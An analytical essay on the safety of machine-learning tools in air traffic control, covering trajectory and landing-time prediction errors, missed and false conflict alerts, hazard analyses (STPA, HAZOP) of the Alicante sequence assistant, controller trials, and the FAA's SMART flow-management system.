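Suppose a tool forecasts a ground speed of 450 knots and the aircraft actually flies at 465. After ten minutes it is 2.5 nautical miles ahead of the forecast, which is half of a 5-mile separation minimum. If it is following another aircraft on the same track and the tool predicts a gap of 7 miles, the real gap is 4.5 miles and the tool has missed a conflict. If the aircraft instead flies 15 knots slower than forecast, the tool can raise a false alert by predicting a gap of 4.5 miles when the real gap will be 7.

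A designer could catch the first case by adding a margin of 2.5 miles, so that the tool warns about any predicted gap below 7.5 miles. But if predicted gaps of this size are evenly spread, the tool would also give 50% more warnings. The margin has to grow with the look-ahead time, because the same error grows from half a mile after two minutes to 5 miles after twenty.

### Error figures from four studies

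Pepper, Keane and colleagues tested their predictor on a week of traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its average error was 16.8 knots in airspeed and 566 feet per minute in descent rate, compared with 23.0 knots and 1,009 feet per minute for BADA alone. This is a large improvement, but a persistent error of 566 feet per minute would use up the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum in 1 minute 46 seconds. The test also used weather data reconstructed after the event, whereas a live tool would have only a forecast.

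Figuet and colleagues trained a model on a month of traffic above 19,500 feet in Switzerland to forecast trajectories 60 seconds ahead. Its average error at 60 seconds was about 220 metres, compared with 320 metres for a straight-line forecast. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was about 500 metres, so a few forecasts were far worse than the rest. These large errors probably occur in turns, when straight-line alerts are also least reliable.

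Petit and colleagues predicted trajectories about two minutes ahead. Their best model had 31 to 41% less error than an older kind of generative model, by a measure that counts only the closest of 20 forecasts. They note that, by this measure, a model with one accurate forecast and 19 scattered ones scores as well as a model whose forecasts are all close to the truth. Only the second model would be useful for detecting conflicts, so they also score the whole spread of forecasts.

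These three studies measure errors in position, speed or descent rate, and none reports a rate of missed or false alerts over ordinary traffic. *The Concept of an Early Warning System for Supporting Air Traffic Control* (2025), from Rzeszów University of Technology in Poland, does report alert errors. Its neural network takes the position, height, speed and course of two aircraft when the second one comes within 25 nautical miles of Warsaw's airport, and predicts whether they will lose separation before landing. The system is meant to give more than ten minutes' warning, compared with one or two minutes from the short-term conflict alerts now in use.

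The developers had only 200 recorded arrivals. They made 160,000 examples by pairing every flight with every other and starting the second flight 0, 30, 60 or 90 seconds after the first. The network classified 86% of the pairs correctly, missed a conflict in 2.82% and raised a false alert in 11.11%.

Those are shares of all pairs, so the miss rate among actual conflicts is higher. The network missed 14% of conflicts if a fifth of the pairs were conflicts, and 28% if a tenth were. The developers also describe dividing pairs, rather than whole flights, between training and testing. With about 1,600 pairs per flight, nearly every flight in the test would then have appeared in training too, and the network might do worse on new flights. Figuet and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each flight in only one set.

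| Study | Data | Look-ahead | Error | Missed and false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepper, Keane and colleagues | One week over England, descending 737-800s | Varies with the descent | 16.8 knots; 566 feet per minute | Not given |
| Figuet and colleagues | One month over Switzerland | 60 seconds | 220 metres on average | One real case, with a conflict in 83% of path pairs |
| Petit and colleagues | 12 days around San Francisco | About 128 seconds | 31–41% below an older model | Not given |
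| *The Concept of an Early Warning System* | 200 arrivals at one Warsaw runway | From 25 miles out until landing | Not applicable | 2.82% missed, 11.11% false, as shares of all pairs |

### An illustration: 20 conflicts in 10,000 pairs

Conflicts are much rarer in real traffic than in the Warsaw examples, so even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 20 will conflict. It detects 95% of true conflicts and gives a false alarm for 1% of the other pairs. The air traffic controller then gets 19 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in six is real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%.

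At the Warsaw network's rate, the same 10,000 pairs would produce more than 1,100 false alerts. The comparison is a little unfair, since pairs in real traffic are often so far apart that any method would rule out a conflict. The developers chose a low threshold because they reasoned that an early warning needs no immediate response and that a missed conflict is worse than a false alert. They cite a 2009 study by Wickens and colleagues, which found that frequent false alarms did not make en-route controllers ignore conflict alerts. But a controller who gets a warning ten minutes ahead can easily put off looking at it, so the finding may not hold for early warnings.

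### Four unsafe advisories

In STPA, these errors become unsafe when they lead the air traffic controller to act wrongly or not to act. All the causes in the table can occur without any component failing.

| Advisory | How it can lead to a loss of separation | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| None given | The air traffic controller relies on the tool and does not look for the conflict | Recorded tracks in which someone had already removed such conflicts; a route that planners moved after training; hot weather that slows a climb |
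| False | The air traffic controller moves an aircraft needlessly towards a third one, or attends to the alert while a real conflict develops | Forecasts spread too widely; an old route in the training data; a clearance that never reached the tool |
| Too late | There is no time left to check it, instruct the crew and hear the readback | A threshold that the forecast passes only at the last minute; slow processing; late information about another aircraft |
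| Withdrawn too soon | The air traffic controller takes its disappearance to mean that the conflict is over | Random variation around the threshold; a slight turn that the model wrongly extends |

Unfamiliar weather can cause missed or false alerts. If an aircraft flying north in a 60-knot wind from the west turns east, the wind adds 60 knots to its ground speed, carrying it 2 nautical miles farther in two minutes. A model with no wind data has to infer the new speed from turns in its training data, and 12 days of data from April may not include similar winds.

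A moved route can have the same effect, especially on a network like that of Petit and colleagues, which uses each aircraft's absolute position to learn where aircraft usually turn. The Warsaw network has a similar problem when a change in the wind makes the airport switch runways, because it was fitted to arrivals on one runway and would need retraining for any other. Someone then has to turn the network off, and an analyst would want to know who does this and how they know to.

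Late advice is often the result of many small delays. *AIRHILT* (2025) tested an assistant that uses cameras and radio calls to warn of runway conflicts. Its first warning came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began, and recognising the speech took 5.9 seconds. An aircraft landing at 140 knots covers about 550 metres in 7.7 seconds. Some delays arise outside the software. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes advice that moves other traffic out of the way of a priority aircraft. The method found a workable manoeuvre in all 575 simulated encounters, but it could not give early advice when the priority aircraft's path became known late. The paper counts how many advisories came at least 35 seconds before the conflict, since people need time to interpret, accept and carry them out.

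A warning can also flicker. Suppose a tool warns when at least 30% of its sampled paths lead to a conflict, and the true figure is 30%. With 100 paths for the aircraft that matters most, chance moves the estimate by about 5 percentage points from one update to the next, so the warning would appear and disappear even if the traffic didn't change. A designer could keep the warning on the screen until the estimate has stayed below, say, 15% for several updates, but false alerts would then stay there longer too.

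### Recordings of conflicts that somebody prevented

The risk that past interventions make a crossing look safe deserves the most attention, because the usual tests of a predictor can miss it. Suppose that in 90 of the last 100 crossings like the one between aircraft A and B, an air traffic controller turned A left, and in the other ten moved B instead. If a model fitted only to the tracks generates 100 paths for A, about 90 will turn left and ten will go straight on towards B. The tool then estimates a 10% probability of conflict, so with a threshold of 30% it gives no alert.

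If the tool predicts that aircraft A will turn and avoid a conflict, it gives no warning, but A will turn only if a controller tells it to. A controller who waits for the warning does not give the instruction, and then the conflict is certain. The forecast was right about past traffic only because controllers did not rely on it then. The model would still score well in a test against recorded tracks, since the recorded aircraft did turn.

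Figuet and colleagues want to use learned turns to dismiss false alarms, for example when a straight-line forecast shows a collision but aircraft always turn there as part of a published procedure. This is reasonable if the crew will turn without being instructed to, but tracks alone don't show whether an instruction prompted the turns they record.

The best remedy is to give the model each aircraft's clearances and have it predict what the aircraft will do if controllers issue no further instructions. Engineers could train it on recorded tracks cut at the next instruction, but in busy airspace this would leave little data for long forecasts. If instructions came at random, every three minutes on average, only about 4% of tracks would run for ten minutes without one.

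The Warsaw developers' method of pairing flights that never met is a partial solution. Because nobody had separated the two aircraft from each other, the pairs include conflicts that live traffic would not. But each path still contains the turns that controllers ordered because of other aircraft that day.

### Do air traffic controllers catch bad advice?

The SESAR project MAHALO ran the most detailed recent experiment on learned conflict advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports simulations with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom were included in the analysis. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a heading for each conflict.

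The advice came from three models. A group model learned from the participants' combined solutions. A personal model copied each participant's habits, although the researchers built it by hand because there was too little data to train one. An "optimal" model was designed to keep aircraft apart with the least detour, regardless of participants' preferences. The display showed the advised heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with both the diagram and a written explanation. Participants worked through two conflicts in all nine combinations of model and display. They could accept the heading, alter it or choose a different manoeuvre, but only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright.

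No source of advice did best in every scenario. In one Italian scenario, participants changed the separation distance of the optimal advice by 0.5 miles on average, and that of the personal advice by 1.6. In the matching Swedish scenario, they changed the optimal advice by 2.0 miles and the personal advice by 0.7. However, the optimal advice came early in Italy, with a target separation of about 7 miles, and late in Sweden, with a target of about 10.5. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of personal style from that of timing and distance.

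More explanation did not increase acceptance and may have reduced it. With the fullest explanation in the second Italian scenario, participants whose usual margins were close to the optimal advice typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by 2.6 miles. Westin and colleagues conclude that explanations should be designed to promote understanding instead of agreement. The result is encouraging for safety because people who could see the advice's goal found it easier to disagree.

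According to CORDIS, MAHALO's research question concerns understanding, trust, acceptance, workload and performance. MAHALO did not test whether anyone would notice dangerous advice. Noticing that a heading leads towards a third aircraft is a different task from adjusting a safe heading to get a preferred margin.

Advice modelled on a controller's own habits might even make errors harder to spot. In an earlier project, MUFASA, 16 air traffic controllers accepted disguised replays of their own solutions more often than other advice, and responded faster. A model that copies a controller's habits will also copy that controller's oversights, which the same controller is least likely to notice when checking the advice. Acceptance also depends on more than the quality of the advice, since some MUFASA participants rejected their own solutions when they thought a machine had produced them. Westin,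 Borst and Hilburn investigated why in simulations with 14 air traffic controllers, reported in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

Unmanned Airspace reports a SESAR trial in March 2025 in which eight experienced air traffic controllers worked with conflict detection alone, with added advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and with added advice based on expert judgement. The organisers said it was too early to give results.

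A direct test would mix a few dangerous suggestions with many good ones, which would take a lot of simulator time. MAHALO's 32 participants handled 576 suggestions in total. If one in 50 had been dangerous, there would have been about 12 dangerous suggestions, and even if participants had caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 22%. Experimenters could insert more bad suggestions, but participants would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work.

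### Safeguards and the data they share

Showing the air traffic controller how confident a prediction is would be the easiest safeguard to add, because a predictor that generates many paths already produces a probability. Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy propose drawing the uncertain conflict area on the air traffic controller's screen. A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 warnings marked "80%" would come true. Figuet and colleagues found that their forecasts spread too widely sideways, which could cause nuisance alerts.

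Calibration is also difficult to check in live use. Controllers act on the warnings, so there may be no losses of separation even if the tool correctly predicted 80 conflicts. The confidence figure also comes from the same model and data as the forecast, so in the case of A and B, the tool would show a reassuring 10%.

A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares the current situation with the training data and warns, or switches the tool off, if they differ too much. It can recognise a heatwave only if temperature is one of the inputs. It cannot recognise a moved route until an aircraft makes the new turn, because the flight looks the same as before up to that point. It would not flag A and B, because their situation is familiar. Checks that use outside information could be more useful, such as the runway in use, the temperature from a weather service, and a list of airspace changes since the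 training data ended.

If the tool is switched off, the air traffic controller may not notice. In Zurich in 2002, the controller could not tell that the visual alert was missing. A detector set to flag the most unusual 1% of ordinary situations would also interrupt the tool in about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary situations.

The strongest of the three is a separate alert based on fixed rules. Existing short-term conflict alerts extend each aircraft's present motion in a straight line, so past interventions and old routes cannot affect their predictions. Such an alert would warn about A and B, but only a minute or two ahead. *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* recommends a backup that uses "a different algorithm or data source". A different algorithm alone is not enough, because the British data feed merges radar and aircraft broadcasts into one track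 per aircraft, and a wrong height in that track would cause errors in both a learned tool and a rule-based alert. A tool that uses only broadcasts depends on each aircraft's satellite navigation, so an alert fed by radar would be a better check on it.

Two methods can also miss the same conflicts because the same situations are hard for both. If each method missed 50 of 1,000 conflicts and the misses were independent, about two or three conflicts would be missed by both. But if 100 of the conflicts involved a turn, and each method missed 40 of those and ten of the others, both would miss about 16, even if their misses were independent within each group.

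The rule-based alert gives less protection if managers use the learned tool to put more traffic through a sector. Under EUROCONTROL's guidelines, as reported in the Warsaw paper, sector capacity calculations should not take a short-term conflict alert into account. That limit does not automatically apply to a planning tool, which is meant partly to make room for more aircraft. If a sector accepts 20% more traffic because of the tool and a detector then switches the tool off, the air traffic controller has to find conflicts by eye in the heavier traffic.

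## Learned advice on arrival and runway sequence

Sequencing tools estimate when each aircraft will land or be ready to leave, then apply a rule that turns the estimates into a runway order. An error of a few seconds can matter a great deal at a runway, where one aircraft may take off less than two minutes before another lands, though it rarely matters in a tool that looks for conflicts ten minutes ahead.

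### Predicting a landing time

Arrival times are particularly hard to predict near a busy airport, because air traffic controllers may still tell aircraft to slow down, circle or leave the direct route to space them out. *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (2025), a study of Changi airport in Singapore, avoids much of this problem by predicting only when each aircraft will come within 50 nautical miles of the airport. An optimiser then plans the rest of the flight.

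Kim, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction*, predict landing times for aircraft in the last 70 miles into Incheon, South Korea. Their neural network takes two minutes of positions and heights for all arriving aircraft together, plus each aircraft's wake category, so it can learn how one aircraft delays another. They trained it on flights from 2023 and tested it on the last tenth of the data. It was more accurate than linear regression and two decision-tree methods.

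The network gives a range for each landing time as well as a best estimate, because small errors can reverse the landing order. Suppose it predicts that aircraft P will land in 600 seconds (standard deviation 40) and aircraft Q in 620 seconds (standard deviation 10). P is first on the best estimates, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 31% chance that Q would land first. The network does not estimate how the two errors are related. If a headwind delayed both aircraft, that chance would be somewhat lower.

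### The Intelligent Sequence Assistant

HAIKU, an EU-funded project on AI assistants in aviation, built the Intelligent Sequence Assistant for the control tower at Alicante, Spain's busiest single-runway airport. The assistant proposes an order for landings and take-offs, and only its landing-time model learns from data.

That model uses boosted decision trees, a long series of small trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by earlier ones. It predicts the number of seconds until landing from an aircraft's characteristics, position and speed. There are two versions, one for each runway direction. According to Stroeve and colleagues, the developers trained them on about 1,000 hours of simulator training sessions with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. The data contain no real flights, and they may include few examples of very heavy traffic because they average 20 movements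 an hour, half the rate in the busiest part of the later trial.

Stroeve and colleagues do not give the model's average error, and neither does the project's own paper, *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025). CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* lists a separate report on the performance of HAIKU's models.

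A conventional optimiser combines the landing times with taxi times, parking stands, take-off slots and constraints from Alicante's air traffic controllers. It looks for the order that lets the last aircraft finish using the runway as early as possible. The user can change the preset time required between consecutive flights.

Fixed rules then produce the explanations. Venditti and colleagues describe four levels of detail: a traffic overview that should take less than five seconds to absorb, a brief explanation of a change (less than ten seconds), the data behind the change (less than a minute), and a log for use after the shift. The brief explanation gives the time an aircraft is expected to use the runway and, after a change, the new order. This lets an air traffic controller see why the tool ranks one aircraft ahead of another, but not whether the landing estimate is right. The prototype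 showed no uncertainty estimates.

### An order that stands if nobody reacts

In an example from Stroeve and colleagues, one aircraft is about to land, a KLM flight is due to take off next, and a British Airways flight is due to land third. The British Airways flight is approaching too fast, so the tool moves it up to second place. The position numbers blink on the electronic flight strips (on-screen labels that show each aircraft's place in the order), and a magenta box marks the change.

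The air traffic controller accepts the new order by letting the British Airways flight land first; there is no "accept" button. To reject it, the controller selects the KLM flight and clears it for take-off, and the tool then restores the old order. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays.

This default saves work in a busy tower. At 40 movements an hour, the runway handles one every 90 seconds, and having to press a button would add a task to each change. The default also does not move any aircraft by itself, because every take-off and landing still needs a spoken clearance.

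However, the strips also serve as the air traffic controller's record of the plan. After ten seconds, that record may contain a sequence that nobody chose. Neither Stroeve and colleagues nor Venditti and colleagues describe a lasting mark to distinguish it from a sequence the controller had accepted. Without one, someone looking back at the screen could easily mistake it for the agreed plan. The log also records every change but has no obvious way to show whether anyone noticed.

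Stroeve and colleagues place the tool at EASA's Level 2A, where the system acts automatically on decisions that a person directs. This level implies too large a role in clearances, which the tool does not give, but it also understates the tool's role in the display, because the tool changes the strips before anyone has made a decision.

### The hazard workshop

Between the project's two rounds of simulator trials, six people spent a day in Madrid looking for hazards. The chairman and secretary both had human factors experience, the tool's product owner was also a tower supervisor, and the other three were air traffic controllers who had used the tool in the first round. The group used HAZOP, applying guidewords such as "not done", "other than" or "too late" to each step of the operation. The steps came from a diagram of what the aircraft, the tool and the controller were doing at each moment.

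The group considered normal use, a change of shift, and a go-around, in which a crew breaks off a landing. It examined what the tool displayed, including wrong output, and how people reacted. It did not examine the data or calculations behind the display because no data scientists took part.

For "not done", the tool fails to notice that one aircraft is catching up with another. The worksheet lists an unsafe landing order as a possible consequence, but the group did not consider this a safety problem because the air traffic controller would still reorder the traffic, perhaps a little late. That is reasonable while controllers still watch for such cases, but less so after a year of reliable alerts. The group was more concerned about "other than", in which the tool raises a false alarm that could reduce trust and produce a more dangerous order.

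The group also discussed a cascade of new orders in heavy traffic, a crew declaring a medical emergency or low fuel, crews not following the new order, network delays and complacency. Its recommendations included:

- changing no more than three strips at a time;
- a short delay before a new order appears;
- a function for accepting or rejecting a new order;
- training in how the tool can fail;
- simulator sessions in which the tool gives wrong advice.

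The air traffic controllers suggested using the tool only some of the time, to maintain their skills. By the end of the day, they and the product owner felt they could compensate for the failures they had found, an informed opinion that nobody had tested.

### Eight sessions in the tower simulator

In spring 2025, eight air traffic controllers with 3 to 17 years' experience each worked a session in a full simulator of the Alicante tower. After training on the tool, which ran on a laptop, they could choose whether to use it in a long exercise that included a period with 40 movements an hour. The researchers then interviewed them about its usefulness, accuracy and performance.

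The air traffic controllers found the explanations clear and saw the visual alerts to possible conflicts as an additional safety net. All eight agreed that the tool adapted properly when they chose a different order.

The controllers wanted changes of order to be easier to see and critical warnings to have audible signals. Updates to the order lagged, and some explanations came too late for controllers to react or were too long for busy periods. The controllers also found the tool rather cautious and sometimes inefficient, partly because each of them worked with different margins. Stroeve and colleagues therefore rate its effect on efficiency as neutral, although its main purpose was to make better use of the runway. Adapting the tool to each controller might help, but the researchers warn that this could reduce its safety value and increase legal risk if someone had set it to use smaller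 margins before an accident.

The air traffic controllers also asked for the blinking and exclamation marks to have clearer meanings. The design team had told reviewers that the tool blinks constantly when a person makes a mistake. Blinking can therefore signal either a new order or an unsafe action. It stops by itself after a new order, so a person who has learned to let it stop could ignore a warning about an unsafe action.

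These are useful findings about the design, but weak evidence about safety. The reported results are mainly opinions from interviews, and nobody deliberately inserted wrong advice, so the sessions can show that people valued correct alerts but not whether they would notice an incorrect sequence. The assessment is also not fully independent, because Barry Kirwan co-wrote it with Stroeve and co-wrote the project paper with Venditti.

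### Why the design was not ready for a working tower

Venditti and colleagues expected the tool to reach technology readiness level 6 by the end of 2025. On this nine-point scale, level 6 means demonstrating a prototype in a relevant environment, here a realistic simulator. Stroeve and colleagues judge that the final prototype completed level 5 but not level 6, because the trial showed that too much still needed to change.

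Some of the changes concern the display, such as faster updates, earlier explanations and an indication of how certain the advice is. The landing-time model needs data from real operations, because unusual winds or a military aircraft with an odd speed profile could cause errors that simulator data would not reveal. A separate safety review found that the developers had not yet analysed how fuel emergencies, hijackings or military activity would affect the tool.

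The organisation was not ready either, because nobody had defined the developers' responsibilities or a way to monitor risk once the tool was in use. In an interview about an imagined near-collision on the runway, a director of the air traffic company said the company would suspend the tool, relieve the air traffic controller and resume work quickly, probably at lower capacity. The director worried most that staff would lose the skills they need when the tool is off.

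### An illustration: 110 seconds to landing

The following numbers are invented. The tool predicts that an arriving aircraft will land in 110 seconds. A departing aircraft needs 80 seconds from its take-off clearance until it is out of the way. If the air traffic controller clears the departing aircraft at once, it will be out of the way 30 seconds before the other lands.

| Case | Arrival lands after | Departure is clear after | Time to spare |
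|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction, prompt clearance | 110 seconds | 80 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Arrival lands 15 seconds early | 95 seconds | 80 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Clearance comes 20 seconds late | 110 seconds | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Both | 95 seconds | 100 seconds | None; 5 seconds short |

Either problem alone is survivable, but if both occur, the arriving crew has to go around, and two aircraft may then be climbing close together. If nobody reacts, the arriving aircraft lands while the other is still using the runway.

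Testing the model and the air traffic controller separately could miss this. A model whose errors stay within 15 seconds would pass a test that allows 30, and so would a controller who always gives the clearance within 20 seconds, but together they could be off by 35 seconds. Designers need to divide the 30 seconds between prediction error and the controller's delay. If they allow 15 seconds for prediction error, the proposal should expire 15 seconds after it appears, only five seconds after the blinking stops. They would also need to set aside some of the 30 seconds for crews who respond slowly.

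Any safety margin here has to come from the optimiser's constraints, including the spacing value that the user can change, because its goal provides none. The last aircraft lands at 110 seconds if the departure goes first, whereas the departure cannot be clear before 190 seconds if the arrival goes first. The optimiser therefore puts the departure first, and would still do so with one second to spare.

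### The two critical scenarios as STPA

Stroeve and colleagues describe two scenarios that could lead to a go-around or, if nobody recognises the danger in time, a runway collision. In the first, the tool moves a departure ahead of an arrival while the air traffic controller is distracted. The controller later returns to the display, hesitates, and clears the departure in the order shown. By then the arrival is too close, perhaps partly because the tool predicted the wrong landing time.

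In the second scenario, the departure is first in the sequence and the tool proposes letting the arrival land before it. The air traffic controller disagrees and clears the departure. The departure leaves safely and on time if the tool is wrong, but if the arrival has taken a shortcut and the tool is right, the arriving crew may have to go around.

The STPA version of these scenarios is an illustration, not an analysis by the HAIKU project. The main hazard is that an arriving aircraft reaches the runway before a departing one is clear of it. A second is that the two aircraft come too close in the air after a go-around. The tool's proposed order stands unless the air traffic controller rejects it, so the control structure includes "reject" as a command from the controller to the tool, along with the controller's clearances to the crews.

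| Unsafe control action | Process model behind it | Missing feedback | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic controller clears the departure when the arrival is too close (first scenario) | "I agreed to this order, and there is still time" | When the order changed, whether anyone confirmed it, and how much time is left | Mark an unconfirmed order until someone acts on it, and show the time left to give the clearance |
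| Tool puts the departure first when the gap is too short | The arrival will land in 110 seconds | How large the prediction errors are in today's wind | Add the likely error to the required gap; compare predictions with actual landings and stop giving advice if the errors grow |
| Tool leaves the departure first after the spare time has run out | The air traffic controller knows about the new order and will act promptly | Whether anyone has noticed it | Withdraw the proposal at a set time and give an audible warning |
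| Air traffic controller clears the departure although the arrival will land too soon (second scenario) | "The arrival is as far away as usual, and the tool is being cautious" | The short cut that the arrival has taken | Show what changed, for example "short cut, 40 seconds early" |
| Tool ends its warning because the air traffic controller has rejected the order | The air traffic controller has considered the danger | Whether the air traffic controller knew about the short cut | Keep a separate warning until the gap is safe, whatever order the air traffic controller chooses |

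The entry for the second scenario treats the clearance as unsafe because of the arriving aircraft's actual position, not because the controller rejected the tool's advice. Rejecting the advice is the right decision if the landing time is wrong. If air traffic controllers were required to follow the tool, some of its errors would cause needless delays and others would lead to dangerous clearances.

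In the first scenario, the tool updates continuously, so it should move the arrival back into first place as the aircraft gets closer. It might do so just as the air traffic controller reads out the old order, especially if the update lags. Freezing the order while the controller gives a clearance would prevent a confusing switch, but it would also hide a real danger. The separate warning in the last row avoids this problem because it does not depend on the order shown.

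The adjustable spacing value belongs in the analysis too. If a controller reduces it during a quiet hour and then hands over to a colleague, the colleague receives more tightly spaced sequences without knowing why. The designers could set a lower limit, display the current value and restore the default at each handover.

### What STPA adds to the workshop's findings

The workshop had already considered wrong orders, late output, overtrust and the need for an accept or reject function. Stroeve and colleagues' scenarios include the distraction, the prediction error and the late clearance. Here STPA mostly helps connect these findings, for example by deriving an expiry time for the proposal from the combined effect of prediction error and delay. It also draws attention to cases where two people or systems act on different information.

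The diagram prepared for the workshop already had separate rows for the air traffic controller's and the tool's models of the situation. But its entry for ten seconds after a speed change shows the controller becoming aware that the tool is reordering the traffic, and the first scenario begins when this does not happen. An analyst using STPA has to ask what feedback would let the tool detect that someone had noticed the reordering. The published design appears to provide none until the person acts.

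As in the in-trail comparison, STPA had the advantage of building on someone else's finished analysis. A HAZOP group could have found the expiry time by applying "too late" to the clearance, and data scientists could have pointed out the prediction errors. The workshop also produced practical points missing from the STPA table, such as limiting a change to three strips and allowing for the difference between the airspeed a pilot reads and the aircraft's ground speed. Stroeve and colleagues suggest possibly adding STPA to their methods, which seems a better use for it here than replacing a one-day workshop.

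STPA also cannot show how often the two delays would coincide, or whether marking an order as unconfirmed would make anyone check it. Stroeve and colleagues recommend inserting wrong orders into further simulator sessions, testing the landing-time model on real traffic, and using computer simulation to estimate how often aircraft would be on the runway when they should not be. The STPA table could help in designing the simulator sessions. For example, experimenters could make an arrival 15 seconds early, have the telephone ring as the order changes, and see whether the air traffic controller still clears the departure. They would need more than eight people, because even if eight people were each shown one wrong order and all caught it, the true miss rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

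### Other learned arrival tools

CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant* describes TADA, a project at an earlier stage, which uses records of air traffic controllers' past work to propose arrival sequences and the flight paths needed to achieve them. By August 2025 the project had completed one of three planned validation exercises, and the other two were due by May 2026. In workshops, controllers wanted nothing more automated than decision support. TADA's planned display includes a "time-to-act" for each clearance, the kind of information the Alicante display lacked in the first scenario.

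CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* covers ORCI, a tool that advises when to turn aircraft to space them properly for landing. Its developers trained models for Lisbon and Barcelona, which have different approach layouts, and report an average error of about 0.4 nautical miles in predicted spacing. At 140 knots, an aircraft covers that distance in about ten seconds. Air traffic controllers reportedly called this a good starting point, but an average does not show how large the worst errors are. Trials with controllers were still to come, and SESAR JU's *ORCI* gives November 2026 as the project's end date.

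In *Dynamic Arrival Prioritization With Target Time Management and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Caranti, Ribeiro and Carré (2025) use a model that learns by trial and error to prioritize arriving aircraft.

CORDIS reports no hazard analysis of TADA or ORCI, and no trial in which either gave deliberately wrong advice. ORCI needs such a trial more than TADA, because advice on the final turn towards the runway leaves little time to notice a mistake.

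## AI tools in live use, including the FAA's SMART system

Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI was not yet in operational use in control rooms. On 21 September, the FAA began using an AI-supported system called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) for traffic around Washington's three main airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November, it announced it was extending SMART to all 22 American en-route centres. The July statement may still hold in a narrow sense, because SMART's recommendations go to flow planners and managers, not directly to the air traffic controllers who keep aircraft apart.

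### What SMART predicts, and for whom

In June 2026, the FAA chose a small company, Air Space Intelligence, to supply two linked systems. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes both. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will become the main software of the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia. It estimates traffic and capacity from flight plans, airline schedules and live position reports. Managers there will use it to adjust schedules and routes, including local detours around storms. SMART adds to FMDS and uses the same data to coordinate flights before they depart, to prevent congestion. *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the contract is worth $875 million over 12 years.

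*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and staffing, to predict where congestion will develop. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center. The recommendations then go to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

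Officials have differed widely on how far ahead SMART will look. At the launch, the FAA described changes to schedules and routes hours or days in advance (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). Before the contract, officials had talked about predicting conditions up to six months ahead (Daleo, *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*). In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy spoke of seeing a problem 45 days ahead and moving some flights by five to ten minutes.

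### Warnings two hours ahead

That month Duffy also described what would be a quite different tool, one for conflict detection. *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies* (Ishara, 2026) quotes him as saying that an air traffic controller would get a notice suggesting a slight change to one aircraft's path, "an hour and a half or two hours before the conflict even happens". The path Ryan traces has no step in which SMART notifies an air traffic controller, and by October the Department of Transportation said that the system does not actively manage aircraft in flight.

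The word "conflict" may cause some of the confusion. When the FAA announced the contract, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, spoke of "thousands of scheduling conflicts" that become delays. Two flights that need the same runway at the same minute have a scheduling conflict, but one of them can wait at the gate.

Predicting a loss of separation between two particular aircraft two hours ahead would be very hard. A 15-knot error in ground speed becomes a 30-nautical-mile error in position over that time, six times the usual en-route separation minimum. A flight that takes off ten minutes late and cruises at 450 knots is 75 nautical miles behind. A tool that allowed for such errors would warn about many pairs of aircraft that were never going to lose separation.

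These errors matter much less in flow planning because it counts aircraft instead of comparing pairs of them. At 450 knots, a 30-mile error is four minutes of flight, which hardly changes how many aircraft a planner should expect in a sector between 17:00 and 18:00.

The distinction also limits which accidents SMART could prevent. Ishara describes an April incident in which two Southwest Airlines jets came within 500 feet of each other over Nashville, attributes it to an air traffic control instruction, and writes that SMART's predictions are designed to prevent such errors. But a wrong instruction takes effect within minutes, and planning done hours earlier could help only indirectly, by giving the air traffic controller fewer aircraft to handle. If the FAA later adds the notices Duffy described, SMART will be advising people responsible for separation, and the FAA will need a new hazard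 analysis for that use.

### Supporters and critics

The FAA promotes SMART mainly as a way to reduce delays. Bedford told a Senate hearing that current traffic management is "chaotic" and that the FAA should not let airlines schedule flights however they want, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and says that people will always manage the airspace.

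Airlines for America, which represents the major airlines, praised SMART's potential to improve safety, capacity and efficiency, and said the work was in its initial stages. Lawmakers quoted a Politico report in which airline industry officials said the tool was not "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said that it had not taken part in the design, testing or implementation of SMART and so could not comment on its effect on the workforce. The FAA therefore went ahead without the union's help in finding out how the tool would fit into its members' work. The interval management analysis may have suffered from a shortage of such help.

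Dave Riley, a retired air traffic controller, told NPR that he was not worried about the software going rogue, because people would still keep aircraft apart. He doubted that the software would do much about the shortage of controllers, which he considered a bigger problem.

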